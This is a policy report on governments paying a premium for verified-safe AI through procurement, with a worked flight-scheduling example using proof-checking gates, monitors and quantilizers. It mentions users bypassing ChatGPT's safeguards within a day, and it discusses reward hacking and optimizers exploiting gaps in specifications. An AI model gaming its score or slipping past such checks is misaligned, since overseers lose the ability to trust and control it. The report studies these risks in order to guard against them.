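# Government purchasing as a way to require verified-safe AI at a higher price

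## What is being bought, and what verified-safe AI means

In public procurement, governments buy goods and services, usually under a written contract that suppliers have competed for. Governments buy artificial intelligence this way too, from chatbots that answer citizens' questions to programs that plan operations. Some people who worry about AI safety propose that a government buy only AI that comes with checkable evidence that it stays within stated limits, and pay more for it. The government would get safer systems. Suppliers that had done the work for one large customer might then sell the result to others, although a government contract would not oblige them to.

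A contract for safe AI must define "safe" precisely enough for someone to check whether the supplier has delivered it. AI safety research describes two kinds of system that a buyer could ask for. Guaranteed-safe AI comes with a checkable argument that it meets a precise safety requirement. Mildly optimizing AI is designed to stop short of the highest-scoring action it can find. This report calls both "verified-safe AI", but includes a mildly optimizing system only if someone has checked the limits on its optimization.

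### Guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the framework in a position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They start with the weakness of testing. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. If human drivers begin driving more aggressively around such cars, the figure may no longer hold. Testers also miss problems, as they did with ChatGPT, which went through several months of evaluation before its release. Users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

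The framework has three parts besides the AI itself. The *world model* is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and how its outputs change them. The *safety specification* states precisely which outcomes are unacceptable, or how probable they are allowed to be. The *verifier* is the procedure or program that checks whether the AI meets the specification within the world model. The *certificate* is the proof or other evidence that the verifier checks.

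The world model is the least familiar of these, and the framework needs it because most safety requirements concern consequences. A verifier can check that a program never prints a password by looking at the program alone, but to check that a program never causes an injury, it also needs a model of which outputs lead to injuries. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to make cautious assumptions where those effects are uncertain. They also want the specification to reflect the risks that society is willing to run, ideally after collective deliberation. In a public purchase, the agency that writes the requirement would make much of that choice.

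The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system meets the specification for every possible input. A weaker one is an upper bound on the probability of a violation. An estimate that converges to such a bound only as computing time grows without limit is weaker still. The paper grades verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing gets a 1, and automated red-teaming, in which a program searches for inputs that make the system fail, gets a 4 or 5. Strong guarantees begin at 8, where the verifier can at least measure how much of the space of possibilities it has not yet covered.

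The scheme is attractive to a purchaser because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough to check a formal proof, so the buyer has to trust that code but does not need to understand the AI or the proof.

The buyer does have to trust the world model, because every guarantee of this kind is relative to it. Even a flawless proof guarantees little about the real world if the model is poor. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this effect. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the specification will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If the chance of error is one in ten thousand per step and the proof covers a thousand steps, the guaranteed probability is about 90 percent.

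An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. The paper replies that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that any other method of making AI safe also relies on assumptions about the world but leaves them unwritten. This seems right, and a buyer can dispute a written assumption before signing. But a written assumption can still be false, and nobody yet knows how to write a model that would give much assurance about an AI that deals with people in open-ended ways.

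Part of the answer is to keep checking after delivery. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold on the road. If those assumptions fail, a backup system takes over, because switching off the controller of a moving car would not be safe. The backup follows fewer safety rules and relies on weaker assumptions about its surroundings. An operator can also approve the AI for a limited period and verify it again before the next one, so that each proof has to cover a shorter time.

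Verified-safe AI is closer to being a product for automatic controllers and aircraft than for general-purpose assistants. Engineers routinely write safety specifications for automatic controllers, and they have built world models by hand for aircraft. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, launched the largest public effort in the area, the Safeguarded AI programme, in 2024, partly to build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. Later targets include transport routing and fleet planning, where the product could be a planning tool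 whose recommendations carry guarantees relative to a formal model. A purchaser in 2026 would do better to look for verified safety in narrow tools like these than in a general chatbot.

### Mild optimization

Mild optimization addresses a different worry, that the goal given to the AI may be slightly wrong. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains the idea with a machine told to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, while a strong one might go to enormous lengths to raise the probability that at least one car is pink from 99.9 percent to 99.99 percent, because that is still an improvement by its own measure.

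Strong optimization is risky because the score never captures everything the user cares about. Taylor et al. (2016) quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that when the objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer will often push the others to extreme values. A scheduling program scored only on fuel use may cut crew rest to nothing if that saves a little fuel. Errors in the score are also most likely to matter when actions are extreme, because the designers never considered such actions when they wrote it.

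Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that under strong enough optimization a harmful gap between score and intention is plausibly the normal case, and that nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper on methods that pick a language model's answers by score, distinguishes four patterns as optimization gets stronger: true quality may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is wrong by the same constant everywhere does no harm, since it still ranks every answer correctly. An imperfect score therefore doesn't by itself show that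 a system needs restraining, but restraint is a sensible precaution where the buyer cannot tell which pattern applies and a bad outcome would be serious.

Restraint is harder to build than it sounds, because an instruction to stop at "good enough" does not rule out extreme plans. Taylor et al. imagine a system told to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9 percent probability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would meet the goal. The best-known alternative is the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted set of actions and has a mathematical bound on expected harm.

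A mild optimizer performs worse when the score is right, because it will often pass over the highest-scoring action, which is then the best one. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), writing for Google DeepMind in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, expect the loss to be significant, because limiting optimization restricts the system's planning everywhere, not just where it is dangerous. They doubt that the safety gained will justify the loss. This is a forecast, since they add that most methods of limited optimization had not been tried in the most advanced systems. The exception they name is a method that trains an AI over short horizons and rewards plans an overseer approves of.

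### From requirement to contract management

A government purchase goes through a set order of stages, and requiring verified safety would add work at nearly all of them. In the U.S. federal government, for example, the main rulebook for buying is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, a guide to its recent rewriting by the law firm Fox Rothschild, describes a revised part that follows the order of a purchase: pre-solicitation; solicitation, evaluation and award; and post-award. For AI, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, divides the process into more stages in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025).

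The agency first decides what it needs. OMB directs it to bring together staff from different offices, draw up an initial list of risks and judge whether the use is likely to be "high-impact", which roughly means that the AI's output would be the main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, their safety or critical infrastructure. The agency would have to start writing a safety specification at this stage, at least in ordinary language. It then does market research to find out what suppliers can offer, if possible through demonstrations in conditions close to real use. If no supplier can produce a certificate for the kind of system in question, the agency should learn this before it announces a competition that nobody can enter.

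Next the agency writes the solicitation, the document that states its requirements and invites offers. For verified-safe AI, the agency would need to specify the world model in the solicitation or explain how it will judge the world models that suppliers propose. Otherwise each supplier could choose the world model used to prove its product safe.

The agency then compares the offers using the award method stated in the solicitation. OMB also requires it to test the proposed systems as far as practicable. A certificate would give the agency something else to check, alongside these tests, before it awards the contract.

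Acceptance is when the buyer confirms that the supplier has delivered what the contract requires. For ordinary software, running it can be enough. When a system comes with a certificate, the agency must also confirm that the proof applies to the version delivered, which Ammann still lists as an open problem.

Contract management lasts for as long as the agency uses the system. OMB wants contracts to let agencies evaluate an AI system regularly, for instance every quarter, on data the supplier should not be able to see. It also encourages agencies to require that suppliers meet performance standards before installing a new version, or return to the old version if the new one falls short. This stage matters more than usual for verified-safe AI, because a software update or a change in the surroundings that the world model left out can void the certificate. When the contract ends, the agency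 secures its data and any continuing rights it has.

### A purchase requirement is not a regulation

A purchase requirement applies only to what the government buys for itself. It binds only suppliers that want the contract, whereas a regulation binds everyone within its scope and penalizes those who disobey, even if they never deal with the government. A company that finds a purchase requirement too burdensome can decline to bid and keep selling the unverified product to other customers. If it bids and then fails to deliver, the government has a customer's remedies, such as rejecting the product or ending the contract. OMB makes the same distinction by excluding from its purchasing guidance any regulatory action about AI that agencies do not use themselves.

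A regulation and a purchase requirement also differ in who pays. Suppliers and all their customers share the cost of complying with a regulation. With a purchase requirement, the government pays at first, out of public funds, for a benefit that may stay within its own offices. This makes the requirement easier for an industry to accept but harder for a budget officer to defend.

### The price premium and an example

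The cost to the buyer is larger than the difference between two price tags. The *price premium*, in the sense that matters for this proposal, is everything the buyer gives up for verified safety, and it has four parts:

- **Price.** The supplier charges more, since someone has to write the specification, build the world model and find the proof.
- **Performance.** The verified system may be slower or less capable, or may turn down good options that it cannot show to be safe. This part never appears on an invoice and is easy to overlook.
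- **Delay.** Verification takes time before first use, and perhaps again at each update. Meanwhile the agency works with an older tool or with none.
- **Choice.** Fewer suppliers can meet the requirement. OMB counts on competition to bring agencies better systems at lower cost and warns against dependence on a single vendor, so a narrow field today can turn into a higher price later.

A hypothetical example puts figures on some of these parts. A federal agency spends $400 million a year on transport flights and wants an AI tool to schedule them. The ordinary tool costs $10 million a year. A verified tool costs $12.6 million a year and comes with a certificate that its schedules respect stated limits, such as those on crew duty hours and fuel reserves, given a world model of the aircraft, crews, airfields and weather. Because the verified tool leaves wider margins, its schedules cost 0.5 percent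 more to fly. The example has no figures for delay or for the narrower choice of suppliers.

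## Three views on requiring verified safety through government purchases

The verified scheduling tool would cost an agency $4.6 million a year more than the ordinary one, with $2.6 million of that in price and $2 million in extra flying costs. Some people think governments should accept costs like this, because a large customer can demand safety that the market does not yet supply. Contractors' associations want agencies to buy what the market already sells, on roughly the terms other customers get. Some procurement lawyers and civil-liberties groups worry that officials are using contracts to make rules that legislatures should make.

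Most of the arguments from 2026 concern tests, audits and data terms, and hardly anyone in this debate writes about proofs. Some of these arguments apply to verified-safe AI better than others.

### Require safety and pay for it

Leila Doty and Lauren Sarkesian made an early version of the case in *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool* (Issues in Science and Technology, February 2021). They begin with the problems that arise when agencies buy AI without asking for evidence. U.S. Customs and Border Protection bought a biometric recognition system and then could not explain its failure rates, because the vendor treated the technology as proprietary. Governments also use AI in policing and health care, where, as in border control, such failures can do serious harm. Doty and Sarkesian doubt that the cheapest product is good value for these uses if another is more accurate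 and open to inspection.

A government can also ask vendors for safeguards without passing a new law. Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari make this point about U.S. states in the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026). They analysed AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found that 77 percent of the provisions were boilerplate. Only 5.3 percent dealt with transparency and 2.4 percent with fairness and accountability. These shares are a crude measure, since one well-written clause can matter more than pages of boilerplate. But some of the contracts run for a decade or more, so an agency that forgets to ask for a safeguard may go without it for a long time.

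Jessica Tillipman, who directs government procurement law studies at George Washington University, criticizes this way of governing AI but gives the clearest account of how it would work. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Tillipman (2026) explains that an agency can use a safety evaluation as a "floor" or as a "discriminator". A supplier that fails a floor cannot win the contract. A discriminator is optional, but suppliers that complete the evaluation get a better rating. She thinks the discriminator is often more powerful at first, because suppliers adapt before an agency announces a mandate, and the agency can turn it into a floor later. A discriminator would also suit verified-safe AI better for now, because an agency could give credit for a certificate without excluding the many suppliers that cannot yet produce one.

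The most ambitious argument is that public money can create a first market for safer AI. In *Catalytic Regulation*, the law professor Yonathan Arbel (2026) uses seat belts as a precedent. Ford offered them for a $9 surcharge in 1956 and gained no competitive edge. Volvo made the three-point belt standard in 1959, nine years before U.S. law required seat belts in new cars, and built its reputation on safety. Arbel wants governments to help AI companies compete on safety as Volvo did, because a company that develops a safety technique pays for it, but competitors can copy it once it is public. Under his proposed "AI Safety Charter", companies that lead on safety would get priority in federal procurement, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data. His model is Operation Warp Speed, the U.S. programme that used federal money and purchasing power to speed up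 COVID-19 vaccines.

The comparison with vaccines is weaker than it looks, because buyers knew what a successful vaccine would do and how to test for it in a clinical trial. Arbel concedes that AI has no equivalent of the three-point seat belt yet, and that nobody has a complete list of criteria for a safe system. He would start with common-sense requirements and revise them once or twice a year. He also notes that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability. An agency that paid extra for a high score might therefore get a more capable model but no more safety than it would have had anyway.

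Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, treat procurement as one of several market forces that could make AI safer, along with insurance, auditing and investors' checks. They point to the U.S. military, which has a $916 billion annual budget and strict standards that suppliers, including foreign ones, must meet. They also argue that NASA's demands for reliability during the Apollo programme pushed its contractors to improve microelectronics, navigation and software, and that civilian industry later used the results. But NASA also paid to develop much of what it demanded, so Apollo is better evidence for funding new technology than for attaching a requirement to the purchase of a commercial product. Moreira Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of meeting strict procurement standards keeps some companies out and may reduce competition.

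The most specific proposal comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. In its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), the group's president, Brad Carson, asks the U.S. administration to give federal contracts only to developers that have completed a safety evaluation and received a "greenlight" to release their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already tests advanced models under voluntary agreements, would develop the evaluation methods. The rule would cover developers that spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past year or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. Evaluators would first check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

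Carson treats contracts as a way to start enforcing at once. He also wants Congress to put the system into law, with civil penalties, because the next president could easily reverse an executive order. A greenlight would mean that evaluators had judged a model fit for release. Unlike a certificate, it would not show whether the model's flight schedules respected limits on crew hours.

The proposals differ in the evidence they ask for and in what the supplier gets for providing it:

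| Proposal | Evidence | What the supplier gets |
|---|---|---|
| Issues in Science and Technology | Audits of the model, disclosure of training data, a statement of effects on privacy | Eligibility for the contract |
| Moreira Tomei and colleagues | Results on risk benchmarks set in advance | Easier entry to government contracts |
| Arbel | Certification of properties such as resistance to malicious inputs | A tax credit for its customers; priority in procurement for leaders on safety |
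| Americans for Responsible Innovation | A completed evaluation and a greenlight | Eligibility for federal contracts |
| Federation of American Scientists | A fact sheet about the system, plus a review whose depth depends on the risk | Award or renewal of a state contract |

None of these writers asks for proof that a system is safe. Arbel writes of "verified-safe systems", but he means systems that have passed a certification. Most of the evidence these writers ask for would probably fall in the lower half of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for verifiers, and some of it, such as disclosure of training data, is not verification. They also don't say how much extra an agency should pay. Paying a premium for proved safety therefore goes well beyond what its nearest supporters have proposed. They could reply that an agency can begin with tests and raise the standard as better evidence becomes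 available, which is reasonable if agencies do raise it.

### Buy commercial AI quickly

The opposing case starts from the way governments buy ordinary commercial goods. Tillipman (2026) explains in *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* that the FAR generally steers agencies that buy commercial products towards the terms other customers accept. The aim is to buy what the market already sells instead of paying someone to develop it again. This is appealing for AI because products improve quickly, and an agency that needs its own version will usually get it later than everyone else.

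Contractors' associations made the argument in 2026, after the General Services Administration (GSA), the U.S. government's main civilian purchasing agency, proposed a standard clause for AI contracts. The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* supports the aim of protecting government data but warns that burdensome terms would leave the government "less, not more, secure". In the Coalition's account, each special requirement adds to the cost of compliance, and some companies decide that government business is not worth it. Fewer bidders then compete, so prices rise, and commercial purchasing gradually turns into custom development, which is slower to deliver and more expensive to maintain. BSA, a software trade group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and IBM, also predicted less competition and higher costs, according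 to Nextgov's *Trade and industry groups warn of risks in GSA’s draft AI procurement guidance* (2026).

One of the Coalition's examples should worry supporters of safety requirements too. The draft gave the government exclusive ownership of improvements made under a contract. The Coalition points out that a contractor that found a better way to make AI safe while working for an agency could not have used it in its commercial products. Such terms would keep the benefit inside the government and defeat the purpose of a first market.

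For verified-safe AI, though, the most serious objection concerns the supply chain. Most companies that sell AI to the government build on another company's model. The same association, now called the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, explains in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), filed in August, that the big model providers sell on standard terms they do not negotiate and do not issue assurances for individual contracts. The contractor cannot inspect the training data or the model's internal logic, and it may learn that the provider has changed the model only from published release notes.

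A contractor in that position would struggle to promise a certificate for the model, let alone keep it valid through every update. It could more plausibly certify its own layer around the model. For example, a scheduling company might run every proposed schedule through a checker for crew hours and fuel reserves and reject those that fail, without knowing how the model produced them. This is another reason to expect verified safety in narrow tools first.

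The Coalition also objects to absolute promises. Under the revised clause, a language model "must be truthful". The Coalition replies that no current model can guarantee this, so contractors would face penalties for a known limitation of the technology. It wants them to promise "commercially reasonable efforts" instead. That standard is fair for a general chatbot, but an agency paying for a guarantee cannot accept it, because a supplier can make every reasonable effort and still deliver a system that breaks the specification.

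Its practical suggestions are more useful to a safety-minded buyer. Agencies could accept security certifications that model providers already publish, or GSA could negotiate terms directly with the leading model companies and publish a list of those it had accepted. Direct negotiation would let GSA request safety evidence from the companies that can produce it, and small contractors would not each have to extract promises from a much larger supplier.

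The effect on smaller companies is a common concern. The Professional Services Council, another contractors' group, welcomed several of GSA's revisions but still asked for a phased timetable and lighter burdens on small businesses (PSC 2026). Tillipman agrees that fixed compliance costs weigh most on small and mid-sized AI companies, since large ones have whole divisions for government work. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that wrongly certifies compliance may owe three times the government's loss. A small company might reasonably decline to sign a safety certificate that depends on another company's model.

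The Pentagon has argued for speed more strongly than the contractors have. In a January 2026 AI strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth treated slowness as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", according to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026). But his department did not want commercial terms, and the same memo told officials to require suppliers to permit "any lawful use" of their AI, regardless of the suppliers' own policies.

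The industry's warnings are predictions by sellers about terms they dislike, and those terms mostly concerned data ownership, foreign components and political neutrality. The warnings are evidence that contractors resist requirements peculiar to the government, but contractors might accept a safety certificate more or less readily than those terms. Tillipman observes that federal contracts bring in only a small fraction of leading AI companies' revenue, so the companies can afford to refuse them. Yet in her experience, government contractors rarely refuse; they lobby and litigate over the terms and then comply.

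Buying on commercial terms also has drawbacks. In a paper on the Pentagon's AI agreements, Tillipman (2026) concludes that the more important failure is the government's inability to get adequate transparency, audit rights and safeguards when it buys AI through commercial channels. She also accepts that special terms have a price. In *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition* (2026), she argues that a contract requirement must be definite enough for a supplier to price and perform. If someone can write a good safety specification, it would pass that test more easily than much of what GSA proposed.

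### Do not govern AI by contract

Tillipman mainly objects to what she calls "regulation by contract". In *Military AI Policy by Contract* she argues that the rules for military AI increasingly come from agreements between the government and individual companies. Nobody debates these agreements in public, they bind only the parties that sign them, and the parties can change them at will. In early 2026, after a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive announced new limits on domestic surveillance under its Pentagon agreement by posting an internal memo on social media. Tillipman thinks Congress and the courts should decide questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

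Part of the problem is that contract limits on how an agency uses a system are hard to enforce. If the agency breaks them, the supplier under a standard federal contract usually has to keep working and claim money later, after the harm has happened. This is a strong argument against relying on contracts to restrain the government, but a weaker one against requiring verified safety, because that duty falls on the supplier. An agency can refuse to accept a system that arrives without a valid certificate. Tillipman herself draws a similar distinction, calling procurement weak at constraining the government but highly effective at conscripting its suppliers.

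That effectiveness also worries her, particularly when outsiders cannot see the standard. A 2026 executive order created a voluntary process for evaluating frontier models, with a classified benchmark for deciding which models it covers. She warns that agencies could make participation a condition of sale, leaving suppliers little chance to challenge a threshold they had never seen. She would keep the attack methods and threat details secret but publish the general method and let accredited outside assessors do the testing. The same reasoning applies to a certificate, because the public cannot tell what the proof has established if the specification or the world model is secret.

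Civil-liberties groups add that a government can use its purchasing power to make AI less safe. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Protect Democracy Project and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) (2026) filed joint comments on GSA's first draft, which would have forbidden AI systems to refuse requests on the basis of a supplier's "discretionary policies". They argue that suppliers would have had to remove safeguards and that responsible companies might have stopped selling to the government. They also argue that a privacy provision restricting human access to government data could have prevented the routine checks that catch a malfunctioning system.

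Groups with different interests opposed the refusal term. MacKenzie's *ARI warns GSA* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants safety conditions in federal contracts, expressed "grave concerns" about terms that override suppliers' guardrails. The Coalition for Government Procurement warned that GSA might be unable to buy today's safe commercial models. GSA later dropped the demand that systems produce outputs for "all lawful purposes", and EPIC called the new draft substantially better but still objected to its vague rules on political neutrality. The episode partly supports both sides of the debate. Public comment helped improve a bad draft, but an agency had been able to propose it as a standard term without a vote in Congress.

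These groups want contracts to address safety. EFF calls the use of procurement for policy goals "time-honored and often appropriate", and would deny public money to contractors with inadequate security. Tillipman likewise distinguishes governing a purchase from controlling the supplier's product. She supports testing, limits on the use of government data, and the right to switch suppliers, but objects to clauses that dictate how a company builds and runs what it sells. By this standard, an agency could demand proof that flight schedules stay within crew limits, but requiring the supplier to build the scheduling tool as a quantilizer would be much closer to control.

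Albert Sanchez-Graells argues in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* that British policy on public-sector AI wrongly assumes the public buyer has the upper hand. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, buyers have to turn broad principles such as fairness and safety into workable contract terms, and they are badly placed to do it. Tillipman similarly says that U.S. agencies generally lack the expertise and facilities to assess an advanced model. Certificates would help with part of this, since the buyer would only have to check the proof. But somebody would still have to write the specification and judge the world model, the tasks at which an inexperienced buyer is weakest.

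The best reply to all these critics is that every contract has terms. If the agency does not ask for safety evidence, it gets whatever the supplier normally provides, and no legislature debated that either. This reply seems convincing when an agency is buying a tool for its own use and wants it to work safely. It is less convincing when officials choose a requirement mainly to change what the rest of the industry does, which is what supporters of a first market hope for.

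### Where the views divide

Evidence will not settle all of this disagreement. Someone who believes that only a legislature may decide how much risk society should accept will object to some purchase requirements even if they are cheap and work well. But much of an agency's decision about what to buy depends on five questions that evidence and law can at least partly answer.

1. Can the agency specify the guarantee and check it? If the specification is vague, suppliers cannot price it, and officials will decide case by case what it means.
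2. Does procurement law allow the agency to pay the premium? The claim that a purchaser can act without new legislation depends on this.
3. How large is the premium? A few percent on a system whose failure could kill people is easy to defend. A two-year wait for a much less capable tool may not be.
4. Do suppliers respond by building verified systems? They might instead decline to bid, or look for the cheapest evidence that will satisfy the contracting officer.
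5. Do private buyers follow? An agency that only wants to protect its own operations can ignore this question, but the case for creating a first market cannot succeed without it.

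## Whether a purchaser can specify a safety guarantee and check it

An agency has to write down a guarantee before a supplier can price it or a checker can test it. Flight scheduling is a good example because its dangers are familiar and an agency can put numbers on most of them. The numbers below are illustrative, and real aviation rules are more complicated.

### Writing the requirement for a flight scheduler

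Suppose the agency pays for 8,000 transport flights a year at an average of $50,000 each. Every week the scheduling tool proposes a plan that assigns aircraft, crews, cargo and fuel to about 150 flights.

*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a public buyer can turn a principle into a requirement, and the requirement into a contract clause. A clause may set a minimum for every offer, give credit to better offers, or state how the buyer will check the system on delivery. The paper is about how people work with AI, but the method also suits safety limits. For example, an agency can turn "crews must be rested" into "no crew member starts work less than ten hours after last finishing". It can make that a minimum, give credit for a stronger guarantee, and refuse delivery until its own checker has accepted the proof.

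The world model comes first because the specification refers to things the model describes. For each aircraft, the model gives the weight limits and the fuel burned at a given load, distance and wind. For each crew member, it gives qualifications, location and recent working hours. It also includes the airfields' runways and opening hours, the usual delays on the ground, and how far off weather forecasts tend to be. Where the agency is unsure of a value, it should give a range, such as fuel use between 96 and 104 percent of the figure in the manufacturer's tables. Each assumption should have a source, a date and a way of checking it once the tool is in use.

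The specification then states what the plans must achieve:

| Concern | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overloading | Takeoff weight never exceeds the limit for that aircraft and runway | Proof covering every plan |
| Tired crews | At least 10 hours of rest between periods of work | Proof covering every plan |
| Low fuel | Planned fuel on landing is enough for another 45 minutes | Proof covering every plan |
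| Delays and bad weather | For each flight, the probability of breaching a fuel or working-hours limit in operation is at most 1 in 100,000 | Proof of an upper bound, given the world model |
| Too few flights | The tool schedules at least 97 percent of the flights that human planners managed to schedule | Tests on past requests |

The last row is there because a tool that cancelled every flight would meet all the safety limits. Cancelling flights can also do harm, for instance if one was carrying medical supplies. Ammann suggests that a specification might limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing, which would let the agency take such harm into account.

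With 8,000 flights a year, a cap of 1 in 100,000 allows about one breach every twelve years. To be 95 percent confident from real flights that the breach rate is within the cap, the agency would need about 300,000 flights without a breach, which would take more than 37 years. Simulating the flights would be much faster, but a simulator is itself a world model, so the agency would be relying on the same kind of assumptions as a proof does.

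The supplier can add a small program, a gate, that checks each plan the AI proposes and releases it only if it meets the specification. The supplier then doesn't have to prove anything about the AI itself. For the probability cap, the gate calculates an upper estimate of each flight's risk, and the supplier proves that this estimate is never too low under the world model. If no plan passes, the tool has to hand the job to a human planner.

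On delivery, the agency receives the world model and specification in a formal language, the gate software, and a certificate containing the proof. The certificate should also include a digital fingerprint of the software, a short code calculated from the files that changes if anyone alters them. It should list the proof's assumptions, such as that the processor and operating system work correctly.

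The agency runs the proof checker on its own computers, and someone other than the supplier should have written the checker. The agency also compares the fingerprint with the software it is about to install. These steps are fairly mechanical. Most of the human work is reviewing the specification and the world model, and Ammann expects that share to grow as AI takes over the search for proofs. The agency could begin the review by running old plans from its own records through the gate. If the gate passes a plan that the dispatchers remember as dangerous, the specification is incomplete.

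A gate makes updates easier because the supplier can replace the planning AI every month without a new proof, as long as the gate stays the same. A change to the gate needs a new certificate, and so does a change that the world model does not cover, such as a new type of aircraft. The contract should require the old version to stay in use until the checker accepts the new one. It might also make every certificate expire after a year, because aircraft age and airfields change even if the software stays the same. Abbasi and colleagues recommend that contracts require approval for model updates and a record of which version produced each output. With that record, the agency could trace a bad plan to the software and assumptions behind it.

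### Where the guarantee can fail

The world model may be wrong. Suppose the fleet has aged, and its aircraft now burn 7 percent more fuel than the manufacturer's tables show, but the model allows for only 4 percent. The proof is still valid, but aircraft land with less fuel than the specification requires. The agency can catch this by comparing the fuel each flight burns with the range in the model, and it can suspend the certificate if too many flights fall outside that range.

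Rare conditions are harder to catch this way. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the weather model is badly wrong, and that if it is, one flight in a thousand breaches a limit. That alone adds 1 in 100,000 to the expected rate of breaches, which equals the entire cap. A requirement for a very small probability therefore means little unless the agency is very sure of its world model.

The specification may also leave out a hazard. A crew that rests from noon until ten in the evening meets the ten-hour rest requirement but may not have slept. The checker cannot detect this because it compares the software only with the specification. A tool that searches hard for cheap plans is likely to find such gaps, since using crews at awkward hours is one of the few savings the specification still permits.

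Finally, the proof may not apply to the system the agency is running. If the proof covers version 4.1 but the supplier installs version 4.2, the agency can detect the mismatch from the fingerprint. But the fingerprint won't show errors in the data, such as fuel entered in pounds where the software expects kilograms, which would leave the aircraft with less than half the fuel on record. The certificate should cover the settings and data format as well as the program, and the gate should reject implausible data.

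A supplier may not want to show its software to the buyer. Ammann points to zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the private information behind it, but adds that adapting such methods to proofs of this size needs more work. Until that work is done, an agency should probably insist on seeing the gate but let the supplier keep the planning AI secret.

### Specifying mild optimization

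Mild optimization can limit the damage from hazards that nobody wrote down, and one form of it, the quantilizer, has a proven bound that a contract could use. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proved the bound in a 2016 paper, which MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015) summarizes.

A quantilizer needs a *base distribution*, a trusted way of producing actions at random. For the scheduler, this could be the plans that experienced human dispatchers would draw up for a given week, each with the probability that they would choose it. The tool ranks these plans by its score, here low flying cost. It keeps the best-ranked plans that together make up a fraction q of the total probability, then picks one at random, in proportion to its probability in the base distribution. With q = 0.05, it picks from the cheapest 5 percent of the dispatchers' plans.

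The bound on harm takes only a few lines to derive. Write B(a) for the probability of plan a under the base distribution, and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards most plans and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. Since the remaining plans had a total probability of q, it multiplies each of them by 1/q. (If one plan straddles the cut-off, it gets less.) So for every plan:

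Q(a) ≤ B(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the hidden harm from plan a, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives:

expected harm under Q = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ B(a) c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm under B

The derivation requires harm to be non-negative, because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality. It does not use the score, so the bound holds however badly the agency has written the score.

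If the dispatchers' plans cause $200 of hidden harm on average, a quantilizer causes at most $4,000 of harm per plan in expectation with q = 0.05, and at most $20,000 with q = 0.01. The worst case occurs when the harmful plans are also the best-scoring ones. For instance, suppose one plan in a hundred does $20,000 of harm and the others do none, so the average is $200. If the harmful plans are also the cheapest 1 percent, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose one every time.

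An agency can use these limits to choose q. Lowering q from 0.05 to 0.01 adds at most $16,000 to the expected harm per plan, or about 0.2 percent of a weekly flying bill of $7.7 million. If the stricter selection saves more than that, it is worth having even in the worst case, provided the $200 estimate is right and the agency can reasonably put a dollar value on the harm.

The $200 figure is the weak point. *Embedded Agency* (2019) leaves open how to estimate the expected error and how to choose an acceptable level of risk. The agency can check its records for injuries, repairs and complaints that followed past plans, but a rare disaster may not be in them. If one plan in a million leads to a $200 million crash, the risk of that crash alone accounts for the full $200, yet the records from ten years of weekly plans would almost certainly not include one.

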